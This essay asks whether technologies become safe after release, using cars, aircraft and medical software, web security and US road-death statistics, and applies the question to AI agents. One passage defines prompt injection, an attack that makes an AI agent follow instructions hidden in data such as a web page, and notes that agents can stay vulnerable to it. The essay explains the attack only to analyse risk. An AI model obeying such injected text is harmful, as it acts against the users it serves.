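# Do technologies become safe after release? The record of cars, aircraft software, medical devices and web security, and what it implies for AI agents

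## The claim that safety follows release, and how to test it

Hardening means changing a technology after its release so that it causes harm less often or less severely. Car makers added seat belts and airbags decades after the first cars went on sale, and software companies send out fixes for programs that millions of people already run. Many familiar machines became less dangerous this way, so people often expect that any new technology will be released with faults, that use will expose them, and that engineers will remove them.

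The expectation that safety follows release now influences arguments about artificial intelligence, especially about AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as sending messages, running code or changing files, with limited human direction. Companies have already released agents for ordinary use outside the teams that built them, although methods for keeping them safe are still imperfect. The risks of early release may be acceptable if technologies reliably become safer afterwards, but if that happens only under certain conditions, somebody has to check whether agents meet them.

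### Who makes the claim

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the most developed version of this claim. It contrasts two ways that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) might arrive. If it arrives in a sudden jump, developers can learn little from today's weaker systems and can only practice by treating them with more caution than they need. If it is one point in a long series of gradually more useful systems, developers learn how to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one. OpenAI holds the gradual view and concludes that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It therefore practices iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps and applying the lessons from each release to the safety of the next.

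The argument holds only if, as OpenAI expects, the faults of one model teach it something about a stronger successor. The history of cars cannot establish this, because a car maker that moves a badly placed fuel tank has fixed only that model. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and says it may restrict some future models to trusted users. It cites its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early text generator, as an example of excessive caution. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disputes this in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, saying that the gradual release of GPT-2 already was iterative deployment.

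OpenAI's chief executive has since restated the policy and narrowed it. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, ranked iterative deployment among the most important things the company had figured out, but added that it was not the only safety strategy and that he expected periods when serious problems would have to be solved before work went further. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report of a New York Times story, he told a conference in November 2026 that the only known way to make the technology safe is to confront reality. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a statement quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman said those limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows. That plan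 requires some of the safety work to be done before release.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, makes the claim with fewer conditions. In a passage reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he says people will make AI safe by repeated refinement, "as with every new technology (e.g. cars, airplanes, etc)". He grants that mistakes along the way may hurt some people, as cars and airplanes have, but denies that they will wipe out humanity. When he told an interviewer in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that decades of careful engineering made airliners safe, the editors inserted a note that the trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

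Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, tells a similar history but draws different advice from it. In *Draft for comment*, an essay on the philosophy of safety, he writes that much past progress in safety was reactive: "accidents happen, people die, and then we figure out what went wrong". But he adds that safety never comes automatically, and that people need to anticipate more as their technologies grow more powerful. A reader of the draft pointed to an earlier version of the idea that safety comes from learning from accidents. In the 1980s the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, writing with the anthropologist Mary Douglas, described relative safety as a product of "learning from error over time", so a society that permits fewer trials leaves more of its errors uncorrected. The reply in the same discussion was that catastrophic risks leave no room for error.

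The law firm Morrison Foerster makes a version of this argument. It sees AI as following a familiar pattern in which technologies develop faster than the rules, calls AI "early in its lifecycle", and expects safety frameworks to evolve through learning, enforcement and engagement with industry. Calling AI "early" assumes that a safer stage will follow, which is the claim in dispute. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", hold a similar view. As the journalist Derek Thompson summarizes it, they think technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up.

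### What to count

Raw counts of harm are a misleading measure of safety, because people use a successful technology more every year. A rate corrects for this by dividing harm by exposure, which is the amount of use, such as miles driven, flights, patients treated or tasks run. Suppose a country has one million cars, each driven 10,000 miles a year, and 500 people a year die on its roads. Exposure is 10 billion miles, so the death rate is 5 per 100 million miles. Twenty years later the country has four million cars, each driven the same distance, and 800 people a year die. Exposure is now 40 billion miles, so the rate is 2 per 100 million. Deaths have risen by 60%, but the rate has fallen by 60%. The rate shows that a mile of driving has become safer, though the count is still needed to measure the total harm cars cause.

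The measured safety trend also depends on the unit of exposure. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, reports in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that modern commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but he gives the historical trend in deaths per passenger-kilometer. If flights get longer, deaths per passenger-kilometer can fall even if no single flight has become safer.

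A remedy works only in the units that have it. The installed base is all the units in use at a given time, including old ones, and coverage is the share of the installed base that has a given fix. In the earlier example of four million cars, makers might begin to fit every new car with a feature that would prevent a quarter of the deaths. If 250,000 new cars replace old ones each year, coverage is about 6% after one year, half after eight years and complete after sixteen. Lag is the time from when a hazard or its remedy becomes known until most units in use have the remedy. In this example, it is a little over eight years, counted from the first fitting. It is longer if engineers knew of the remedy before they fitted it, and longer still if counted from when somebody first recognized the hazard, so any figure for lag should state its starting point.

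Delay leads to deaths that we can estimate with simple arithmetic. If *E* is a year's exposure, *c* is coverage in that year and *d* is the drop in the death rate that the feature brings, then full coverage would have prevented *E* × (1 − *c*) × *d* more deaths that year. In the example, the feature would save 200 lives a year at full coverage, and coverage averages about one half over the sixteen years, so gradual replacement leads to roughly 200 × 16 × ½ = 1,600 more deaths than fitting every car at once. These deaths occur without anyone being negligent, because cars wear out slowly.

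Software has lags as well. Barak gives the example of MD5, which reduces a file to a short fingerprint so that a computer can tell whether the file has changed. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5 by 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. The example shows that old systems can stay in use for a long time, but not what share of systems had switched to a replacement.

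The claim also depends on what "safe" means. Reliability is working as specified, safety is not doing harm, and security is resisting an attacker. An infusion pump, a hospital device that feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, can have some of these properties and lack others. If a nurse types an extra zero, nothing in the design catches it, and the pump delivers ten times the right dose as instructed, it is reliable but unsafe. A pump that often stops and sounds an alarm is unreliable, but may be safe enough if a nurse is near. A pump that has never failed or hurt anyone may still be insecure because it accepts commands from anyone on the hospital's network.

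Engineers call it reliability growth when a system's failure rate falls as people find and fix faults during use. It is much less clear that security improves in the same way. A vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker can use to make the software do something its owner did not intend, may cause no trouble until someone looks for it. The usual fix is a patch, a software change that removes a known flaw. AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which an AI system follows instructions in text it was supposed to treat as data, such as a web page. An agent can get steadily better at its ordinary work and remain just as vulnerable to this attack.

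### Three claims in one

"Technologies become safe after release" can mean that they eventually become safe, that they do so soon enough, or that they do so without outside force. People conflate these claims, but evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The weakest version of the claim, that hardening happens eventually, is also the hardest to refute, because a defender can always ask for more time. Setting a time limit makes it testable, and the product's working life is a natural one. Units scrapped with a known hazard still in them count against the claim, as does a rate of harm that stays flat through decades of heavy use. Knowing about a hazard also does not guarantee that people will act on it. Crawford recalls that Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin's antibiotic properties, predicted early on that bacteria could evolve resistance, and that doctors overprescribed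 antibiotics anyway.

Whether hardening comes soon enough depends on how much harm people will accept in the meantime, and accident records can't settle that. Altman has said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits (Tangermann 2026, *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*), though he excludes catastrophic risks and loss of control (Sunil 2026, *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*). Once someone sets a limit on acceptable harm, evidence can count against the claim that safety follows release. The claim fails if the harm done before the remedy reaches most units exceeds that limit, or if a single accident exceeds it. It is also doubtful where new hazards appear faster than old ones are removed. Barak worries about this last possibility and rejects the view that AI safety will "take care of itself". Deaths per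 passenger-kilometer in aviation took about 50 years to fall a hundredfold, and he does not think AI's developers have that long.

Testing the claim that hardening comes without outside force requires defining which forces are outside. A firm's own engineering and its customers' preferences count as inside, while regulators, courts, press campaigns and mandates (legal requirements that a product have a given safety feature or meet a given standard) count as outside. A remedy counts strongly against the claim if makers knew about it and could afford it, but its coverage stayed low until a mandate took effect and then jumped. High coverage before any mandate supports the claim, though less firmly than it seems to, since makers may act early because they see a law coming. Liability also makes inside and outside forces harder to separate. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology*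 (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cite aviation and self-driving cars as cases where market incentives can favor safety, but only if people can tell who caused the harm and liability is established. Those incentives therefore already depend on courts, which are an outside force.

Few people argue outright that technologies become safe without anyone forcing the change. Altman came close in September 2026, when Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘Confident’ Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026) reported his confidence in the industry. But Morrison Foerster lists enforcement among the things that will make AI safer, and Crawford points out that workers' compensation laws, which led to safer factories, followed reports by journalists. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that policymakers must invest heavily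 in resilience or be driven to harsher and less effective measures. If government action was part of how earlier technologies became safe, it would be a mistake to cite their history as a reason for governments to wait.

### Four outcomes for a hazard

We classify each hazard separately, because the same car can have one fault that has been fixed and another that hasn't. Each hazard has four possible outcomes.

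- Prompt hardening: the remedy reaches most units in a time that is short compared with their working life.
- Late hardening: the remedy reaches most units, but only after a delay as long as that working life or longer, often because the old units had to wear out first.
- Partial hardening: coverage stalls well short of the whole installed base, or the remedy removes only some of the harm.
- No hardening: the rate of harm does not fall, or the units leave service with the hazard intact.

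Late hardening supports the claim that hardening eventually comes, but it is usually evidence against the claim that it comes soon enough. A writer who has only the long-run trend can report it as a success. None of the four outcomes shows whether the makers had to be forced to act, so that question needs separate evidence in each case.

### What drops out of the histories

Most histories of technology are about technologies that lasted. Suppose engineers manage to harden five of ten dangerous inventions, and buyers or governments abandon the rest. A historian who later studies the machines still in use will find that all five became safer, although only half of the original ten did. Hydrogen passenger airships have no long curve of declining deaths per flight because the business ended soon after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. Withdrawal stops the harm and may fairly count as a success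 for safety, but it isn't hardening and doesn't support leaving a product in use and waiting for it to become safer.

Hazards that nobody counted are missing as well. Road deaths per mile include crash deaths, which the police can attribute, but leave out exhaust because no one can trace a particular case of lung disease to a particular exhaust pipe. Crawford notes that nobody guessed at first that X-rays could injure people, since no one can see or feel them. Early users therefore had no reason to count injuries. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media as a technology whose harms are hard to attribute, and they think the market's incentive to fix things fails there. The two problems compound each other. Makers and regulators work on the hazards they can measure, so those hazards are the most likely to shrink, and Wildavsky warned that suppressing a risk in one place often just moves it to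 another.

A collection of famous disasters, by contrast, makes hardening look rarer than it is, because investigators start work only after something has gone wrong, and a fault that an engineer quietly corrected leaves little trace. A better sample includes every case of a defined kind, such as all the recalls in a given year or all the flaws found in a given body of code, regardless of outcome.

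### Why cars, aircraft software, medical devices and the web

These four technologies have long records, and in each case people outside the manufacturer record some of the failures. They differ in how fixes reach products already in use. A new safety feature in a car mostly has to wait for drivers to buy new cars. Airlines run small, closely supervised fleets that a regulator can ground. A recall of medical devices has to locate them in hospitals or inside patients. A patch for a web server costs almost nothing to copy, so the web offers a test of whether cheap distribution is enough to make a technology safe. All four technologies have survived, and none has had an accident from which there was no recovery, so they provide limited evidence about hazards where recovery from the first failure would be impossible.

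The kinds of evidence available differ across these technologies. Long-run death rates for cars and airliners can show that harm per mile or per flight fell, but they can't separate the effect of safer designs from that of changes in roads, drivers and hospitals over the same decades. Studies that compare similar cars with and without a single feature give better evidence of cause, but little evidence about overall safety. Accident investigations are the main source on software in aircraft and radiation machines. They can reconstruct how a failure happened and who knew of the hazard beforehand, so they are good evidence of how long a known hazard went unfixed, but they are poor evidence of how often failures occur.

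For medical devices, much of the record consists of adverse event reports, which manufacturers, hospitals or patients send to a regulator when a product may have caused or contributed to harm. A report does not prove the cause, and a rise in reports may mean more injuries or only more reporting. Recall records are more reliable evidence of what was wrong and when the manufacturer acted. In software, researchers can date a flaw by finding the first version of the code that contains it, though only for flaws that someone has since discovered. They can also scan the internet to see how many machines still run the unpatched version. These scans directly measure how widely a fix has been applied, which is seldom possible in the other fields, but they do not show how many of the unpatched machines were ever attacked.

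## Theory: why use removes some faults and leaves others

A fault in a design does no harm until somebody uses the product in a way that sets it off. Ordinary use soon exposes the common faults, and engineers can then remove them, but a rare fault may stay in the product for its whole working life. Reliability therefore usually improves quickly at first and slowly afterwards.

### The arithmetic of reliability growth

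Suppose a system has a number of faults at release, and fault *i* shows itself at random, on average λᵢ times per hour of use. The chance that it has not shown itself after *t* hours is exp(−λᵢ·*t*). If engineers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure, the expected failure rate after *t* hours is each fault's own rate, multiplied by the chance that the fault is still there, summed over all the faults:

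*r*(*t*) = Σ λᵢ · exp(−λᵢ · *t*)

A system might have 10 faults that each appear once in 100 hours, 100 that each appear once in 10,000 hours, and 1,000 that each appear once in a million hours.

| | At release | After 1,000 hours | After 10,000 hours | After 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per hour from the 10 common faults | 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| From the 100 rarer faults | 0.01 | 0.0090 | 0.0037 | almost 0 |
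| From the 1,000 rarest faults | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |
| All failures per hour | 0.111 | 0.010 | 0.0047 | 0.0009 |
| Faults still present | 1,110 | 1,089 | 1,027 | 905 |

The first 1,000 hours of use cut the failure rate by 91%, although engineers have removed only about 21 of the 1,110 faults. The next 9,000 hours only roughly halve the remaining rate. Users would rightly think the system much improved, even though nearly all its faults remain.

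The hours in this formula measure exposure, the total time in use across all copies. Ten test machines need 1,000 hours to match the exposure that 10,000 users provide in one hour. Release is therefore a very efficient way to find faults, as long as users report failures and the fixes reach every copy. But the formula treats all failures alike, regardless of severity, and each fault has to cause a failure before anyone removes it. That failure could be as minor as a frozen screen or as serious as an airliner crash.

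How fast the failure rate falls depends on the mix of common and rare faults. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball try to explain why large programs improve more slowly than the formula for a single fault would suggest. After *t* hours, faults that appear much more often than once in *t* hours are mostly gone, and much rarer ones add little, so most failures come from faults that appear about once in *t* hours. If about as many faults appear once in 100 to 1,000 hours as once in 1,000 to 10,000, and so on for rarer faults, the total failure rate is roughly *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth then takes ten times as much total use.

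Reliability can improve even more slowly. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives test data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the system's total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units of time.

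Brady and his co-authors also proved what they call a version of Murphy's law: testing removes the smallest number of faults consistent with the tests the program has passed. Faults outside the tested area all survive, and a change in how people use the program can expose them. In their own work, they had seen that a program that seemed reliable to one team of testers often showed important faults soon after a second team took over. This is a reason to expect release to expose faults that the developer's tests missed, and to distrust a good record when a product moves to new users or tasks.

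### What IBM's customers reported

The best-known data on rare faults come from a 1984 study by Edward Adams of IBM, which covered design errors that customers reported between 1975 and 1980. Adams estimated how often each fault would trouble a single user, and *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces his results for nine major products. Faults that a user would meet once in about 1,580 years or less often accounted for 61.6% of the fixes but 2.9% of the failures a typical user would see. Those that a user would meet at least once every five years accounted for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures. The pattern hardly varied between products. In all nine, the rarest group, with one failure in 5,000 years, made up between 31% and 34% of the faults.

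People find faults this rare only because many machines run the same code. A thousand machines running for five years add up to 5,000 years of use.

The figure of one third is a share of faults, not of failures. By Cobb and Mills's table, the rarest third of faults causes less than 1% of failures. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) misreads the figure when it concludes that testing can find only the faults behind two thirds of failures. If failures happen only by accident, a maker can leave most of the faults in place and still have a reliable product. Adams advised against trying to find them all, because most of the benefit came from removing a few common faults early in a program's service life. After some hundreds of months of use, a typical user did better to wait for a problem than to install every fix in advance, since fixes took work and could introduce new errors.

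Adams's study also undermines two of the formula's assumptions, that engineers remove a fault as soon as it causes a failure and that their fixes work. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, cites Adams's finding that IBM fixed operating system faults the eighth time customers reported them, so each fault caused at least eight failures before it was fixed. Cobb and Mills say Adams traced most failures to an earlier attempt to fix something else. "Most" may be too strong, because Adams's own conclusion was milder and Cobb and Mills were promoting their own method, which avoids such repairs. But even uncommon bad fixes matter, because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, there is no limit to how much damage one can do. They add that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time without trouble.

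### How much a clean record proves

A product that has never failed may still have a failure rate above zero, but we can estimate an upper limit for it. If each trial has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a new operation, and gives it for samples of more than 30.

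Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with a new pump and none comes to harm. The true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.3%, so a million treatments could injure 3,000 people. This limit assumes that later patients and conditions resemble those of the first thousand, so it no longer holds if the pump is next used on children or by untrained nurses.

For software that controls aircraft, the required failure rates are so low that this kind of proof is impractical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, uses the example of a requirement of at most one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of about ten billion hours between failures. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running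 at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and few developers can afford to test more than ten copies.

Butler and Finelli then asked whether engineers could shorten the wait by measuring how fast a program's reliability grows and projecting the trend forward. In one experimental program, removing six faults cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 removals. But each remaining fault would cause failures only about a quarter as often as the one before, so finding the 23rd alone would take some 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the projected wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

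Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit with a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. More confidence requires other evidence, such as experience with similar products, which is also often limited. If a developer's first five designs all met their target and we know nothing else, the chance that the sixth will meet it is six in seven. Even this assumes that the sixth resembles the others, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

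These results concern what testers can show before release. Products in wide use run for far longer in total, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that operating records have shown some complex software to be extremely reliable. They cite American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. But the public bears the risk while this evidence accumulates, and even a fleet's whole life is too short to verify the strictest targets. A thousand airliners flying for 30 years log roughly 100 million hours. If none had a catastrophic software failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 3 per 100 million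 hours, a bound still 30 times the usual requirement of one per billion.

### Why an attacker breaks the model

In the formula, a fault that causes one failure in a billion hours hardly matters. But an attacker who finds it can trigger it at will. Its failure rate then depends on what the attacker wants, and the low rate that users have seen gives no protection. Attackers also have no reason to report what they find, so their discoveries don't lead to fixes. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* describes a similar temptation for governments to keep flaws secret. An intelligence agency that learns of a flaw in a popular program can tell the maker and protect its own citizens, or keep quiet and spy on other countries' citizens.

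Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, illustrates the problem with an imaginary contest over Windows 2000, in which the program has a million faults and each takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. Paddy, a part-time attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year, and Brian, who defends the British Army's computers, can test for ten million. Paddy therefore finds about one fault a year and Brian finds 10,000. That is only 1% of the total, so the chance that Brian has found Paddy's fault is about 1%. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 faults and 10%, but his inputs produce the smaller numbers, which strengthen his point.) Brian would need almost 70 years for an even chance of finding that fault, and by then Paddy would have found dozens more.

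The defender loses because the attacker needs to find only one fault, while the defender has to find that same fault. Anderson's paper on open and closed systems adds that, in the ideal case, making all the faults harder to find doesn't change the balance, since it slows both sides equally.

The example assumes that there are very many faults, all equally hard to find. If only 1% of them matter for security, Paddy needs about 100 helpers, which Anderson thinks is still cheap compared with the defence. Two other changes help the defender much more. A single measure may remove a whole family of faults, as when a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) blocks a common kind of memory error. Or designers can make the part of the system that guards its secrets small enough to check completely. Both approaches remove faults before anyone runs into them, so they can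 work where ordinary reliability growth can't.

### Why makers leave faults in place

Everything so far assumes that engineers want to remove the faults they know about. Economists and security researchers have given several reasons why a firm might not pay for that work.

The most basic problem is that buyers often can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Anderson borrows the economist George Akerlof's example of a market with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which are which and buyers don't, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. At that price nobody sells a good car. Buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000, and only bad cars are sold. Safety works the same way if it costs money and buyers can't see it, because the careful maker has to charge more for a product that looks no better. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler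 Moore Paper* (2007) quotes Anderson and a colleague, who write that developers get no reward for strengthening their code, since most users can't tell good security from bad.

How much independent testing helps depends heavily on who pays for it. The American government's older security evaluations served the government itself, which would rely on the products. Under a later scheme, the Common Criteria, the vendor chose and paid the evaluator. Anderson argues that this encouraged vendors to seek the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions, and reports that the scheme failed in each of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on. These are one expert's disputed cases, so they don't show how often evaluations went well.

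A buyer who can judge safety perfectly may still not pay for it if other people suffer the harm. Anderson writes that computer owners might spend $100 to protect their own machines, but hardly $1 to stop criminals from using those machines to attack Amazon. Anderson's *The Threat* attributes most security failures to one party guarding a system while another bears the loss when it fails. Similarly, a heavier car may protect its driver but put people in smaller cars at greater risk.

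Firms also gain by releasing early. A program becomes more useful as more people adopt it and other companies write software to go with it, and switching to a rival becomes expensive. The first product to attract many users may therefore take most of the market. Anderson regards "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" as rational in such markets. But by version 3 the customers may be unable to leave, which weakens the maker's reason to fix the remaining faults.

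Firms may even have reasons to hide a fault they could fix. In Anderson's experience, security vendors often kept quiet about flaws and released patches only when forced to, for example by television publicity, because a patch contradicted their earlier claims of complete protection. Researchers once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all nine months arguing about which department was to blame.

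### When markets reward safety

However, there is a good case that makers will remove hazards without waiting for a mandate if the market and the courts put enough pressure on them. For a firm that expects to sell for decades, the damage to its reputation from one notorious accident can cost more than the fix would have. Guarantees and trusted brands can keep good products on the market even though buyers can't inspect them. Courts can make makers pay for the harm they cause, so that safety becomes cheaper than negligence. Insurers can charge more to cover dangerous products, and some test equipment in their own laboratories.

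Bank fraud shows how strongly liability can affect security. In the United States, when a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that the American banks suffered much less fraud although they spent less on security. The European banks grew careless, until waves of fraud changed their attitude. The comparison covers only a few countries, which differed in other ways too, but the result is hard to explain by a lack of money or technical knowledge, since the banks that spent more did worse.

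But the American banks were responding to a legal rule, so their success is evidence that liability works and doesn't show what a market would do without courts. The other pressures depend on information. Reputation works only if people can trace an accident to the product's maker. Insurers need records of past losses to set prices, so they struggle with new hazards. Software is even harder to insure, because a single flaw can hit thousands of policyholders on the same day. We should therefore expect the market to deal better with familiar, traceable accidents than with new or hidden ones.

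### How a safe product becomes less safe

Reliability growth assumes a settled design, but success gives people reasons to change it. In 1977 the structural engineers P. G. Sibly and A. C. Walker compared four bridge failures: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907 and Tacoma Narrows in 1940. They argued that in each case engineers had started with a cautious version of a design, seen it succeed, and gone on to build longer or lighter versions. Eventually a bridge failed because of an effect that hadn't mattered in earlier, stronger ones. At Tacoma Narrows, wind set a narrow and unusually flexible deck swinging. The failures came about 30 years apart, long enough for a new generation of engineers to take over the design without sharing their predecessors' worries about it. Four well-known disasters are too few to establish a cycle, but the mechanism doesn't depend on one. A bridge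 that can carry three times its expected load and one that can barely carry it have the same record until the second one falls, so engineers can't tell from a good record how much margin they have left.

Organizations can use up their safety margins without changing the design. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and described a "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a warning sign because nothing bad has followed it. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals of the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. The shuttle returned safely each time, so the damage came to look like an acceptable risk. But the shuttle had flown only 24 times before the accident, and by the reasoning behind the rule of three, 24 successes are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 12% per flight.

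Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, place Vaughan's finding in a wider pattern, in which maintenance and strict procedures seem unnecessary while nothing goes wrong, and managers under pressure move effort from safety to new functions. They also stress that an accident can happen even when every component works as specified, because the danger lies in how the parts and the people interact. Engineers may then have no single fault to remove.

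New features can also make a product less safe. Anderson writes that experienced testers look for faults in recently added code because most faults are there. In the worked example, the system has 0.0047 failures per hour after 10,000 hours. An update that adds one fault of the common kind, which causes a failure once in 100 hours, raises the rate to 0.0147, more than three times as high. Users will soon find that fault, but the next update may bring another. If programmers keep adding faults at a steady rate and engineers remove each one after its first failure, the failure rate eventually equals the rate at which programmers add faults. A product that never stops changing may therefore never become much safer, however quickly its makers fix what users report. A familiar feature can also become dangerous in a new setting, as happened with the 737 MAX and the Therac-25 radiation machine.

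### Predictions

If a technology became safer only because use exposed the faults in a settled design, its rate of harm should fall steeply at first and then level off. If the amount of use is the same each year, the *k*/*t* rule implies that a rate which halves between the fifth year and the tenth will not halve again until the twentieth. Death rates that keep falling by a similar percentage every year for decades would point to other causes, such as new designs, better roads or stricter rules.

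If Anderson is right, old software should become steadily more reliable in ordinary use, while people who search it for vulnerabilities should keep finding them many years after release. If discoveries instead dwindled as code aged, that would mean Anderson's example has too many faults or that defenders are better at finding the right ones than it assumes. Early measurements favour Anderson. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found no evidence that programmers were running out of security flaws to fix in three large projects.

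If the economic arguments are right, affordable remedies should spread early without a mandate where buyers can see the benefit or the maker has to pay for the harm, and slowly elsewhere. Seat belts and airbags are a test of this, because carmakers offered some features before any law required them. Web patches are easy to copy, so servers that go unpatched for years would suggest that the obstacle is the effort of installing patches or the fact that others bear the harm.

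Finally, if success erodes safety, investigators of major accidents should often find a recent change to a trusted design, or a warning that people had learned to ignore. If they mostly find hazards that nobody could have known about, complacency is a poor explanation, and accidents may have been the only way to discover those hazards.

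## Long-run death rates for cars and airliners

The United States has official figures for road deaths and miles driven going back to 1900. The main series is a table from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), which ends in 2024. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, gives a provisional figure for 2025 in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

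| Year | Deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per 100,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 55 | 24.08 | 126.3 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 270 | 14.00 | 125.8 |
| 1956 | 37,965 | 628 | 6.05 | 58.3 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 926 | 5.50 | 54.2 |
| 1979 | 51,093 | 1,529 | 3.34 | 33.6 |
| 2001 | 42,196 | 2,796 | 1.51 | 18.3 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 3,026 | 1.08 | 12.6 |
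| 2021 | 43,230 | 3,132 | 1.38 | 15.3 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 3,294 | 1.19 | 13.2 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 3,324 | 1.10 | – |

A mile of driving in 2025 was about 95% less deadly than in 1921. But Americans drove 60 times as far, so nearly three times as many people died. Annual deaths peaked at 55,600 in 1972. The newest official estimate, in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 16,750 deaths for the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles, down from 1.05 a year earlier.

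The early mileage figures are rough. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* lists 1923 as the first year with an estimate of miles driven and gives a death rate of 18.65 for that year, while FHWA gives 21.02.

Between 1921 and 1937, deaths per mile fell by 42%, but deaths per vehicle hardly changed. People drove the average vehicle about 9,000 miles in 1937, up from about 5,200 in 1921, and the extra driving offset the lower death rate per mile.

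Accumulated experience explains little of the fall in the car death rate by itself. If cars had become safer mainly through reliability growth, the death rate should have depended on the total miles driven to date. That total grew about 34-fold between 1921 and 1956 but only about 4.5-fold between 1966 and 2001, according to FHWA's figures. Yet the death rate fell by a factor of about four in both periods, or a little under 4% a year. Something else must have kept it falling steadily. Since 2001 the fall has slowed to about 1.3% a year.

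### Did the 1966 safety law cause the fall?

In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, under which all vehicles built from 1968 had to meet federal safety standards. Many public-health writers regard the later fall in road deaths as a triumph. In a 2004 letter to the *American Journal of Public Health*, Vernick and Teret, two injury-prevention academics with law degrees, credited vehicle regulation and lawsuits against manufacturers for a fall of more than 70% in the death rate per mile between 1966 and 2001. *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries* counts the 94% fall from 1921 to 2002 among the greatest public-health achievements of the century, although more than half of that period came before the Act.

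Leonard Evans answered in *Evans Responds* (2004) that the death rate had fallen by 72% from 1966 to 2001, but by 75% from 1921 to 1956, when there was no federal vehicle regulation and little litigation to explain the drop. Evans is a member of the National Academy of Engineering, but he had also spent 33 years as a researcher at General Motors, which had opposed some of the rules in dispute, and Vernick and Teret raised this in their letter. The government's table confirms his percentages.

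However, the comparison depends heavily on the choice of years. The rate fell by only 63% in the 35 years just before the Act, from 1931 to 1966. It rose by 12% between 1961 and 1966, so the Act's supporters, who start counting from a bad year, also benefit from their choice of dates. The choice of rate matters too. Deaths per vehicle fell by 54% from 1921 to 1956 and by 66% from 1966 to 2001, which reverses Evans's ranking of the two periods.

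Even if the two falls had been identical, they could have had different causes. Paved roads and more experienced drivers may have produced most of the early improvement, and those gains might not have continued. Evans's comparison shows that death rates were already falling before the government regulated cars, but it doesn't show that regulation had no effect.

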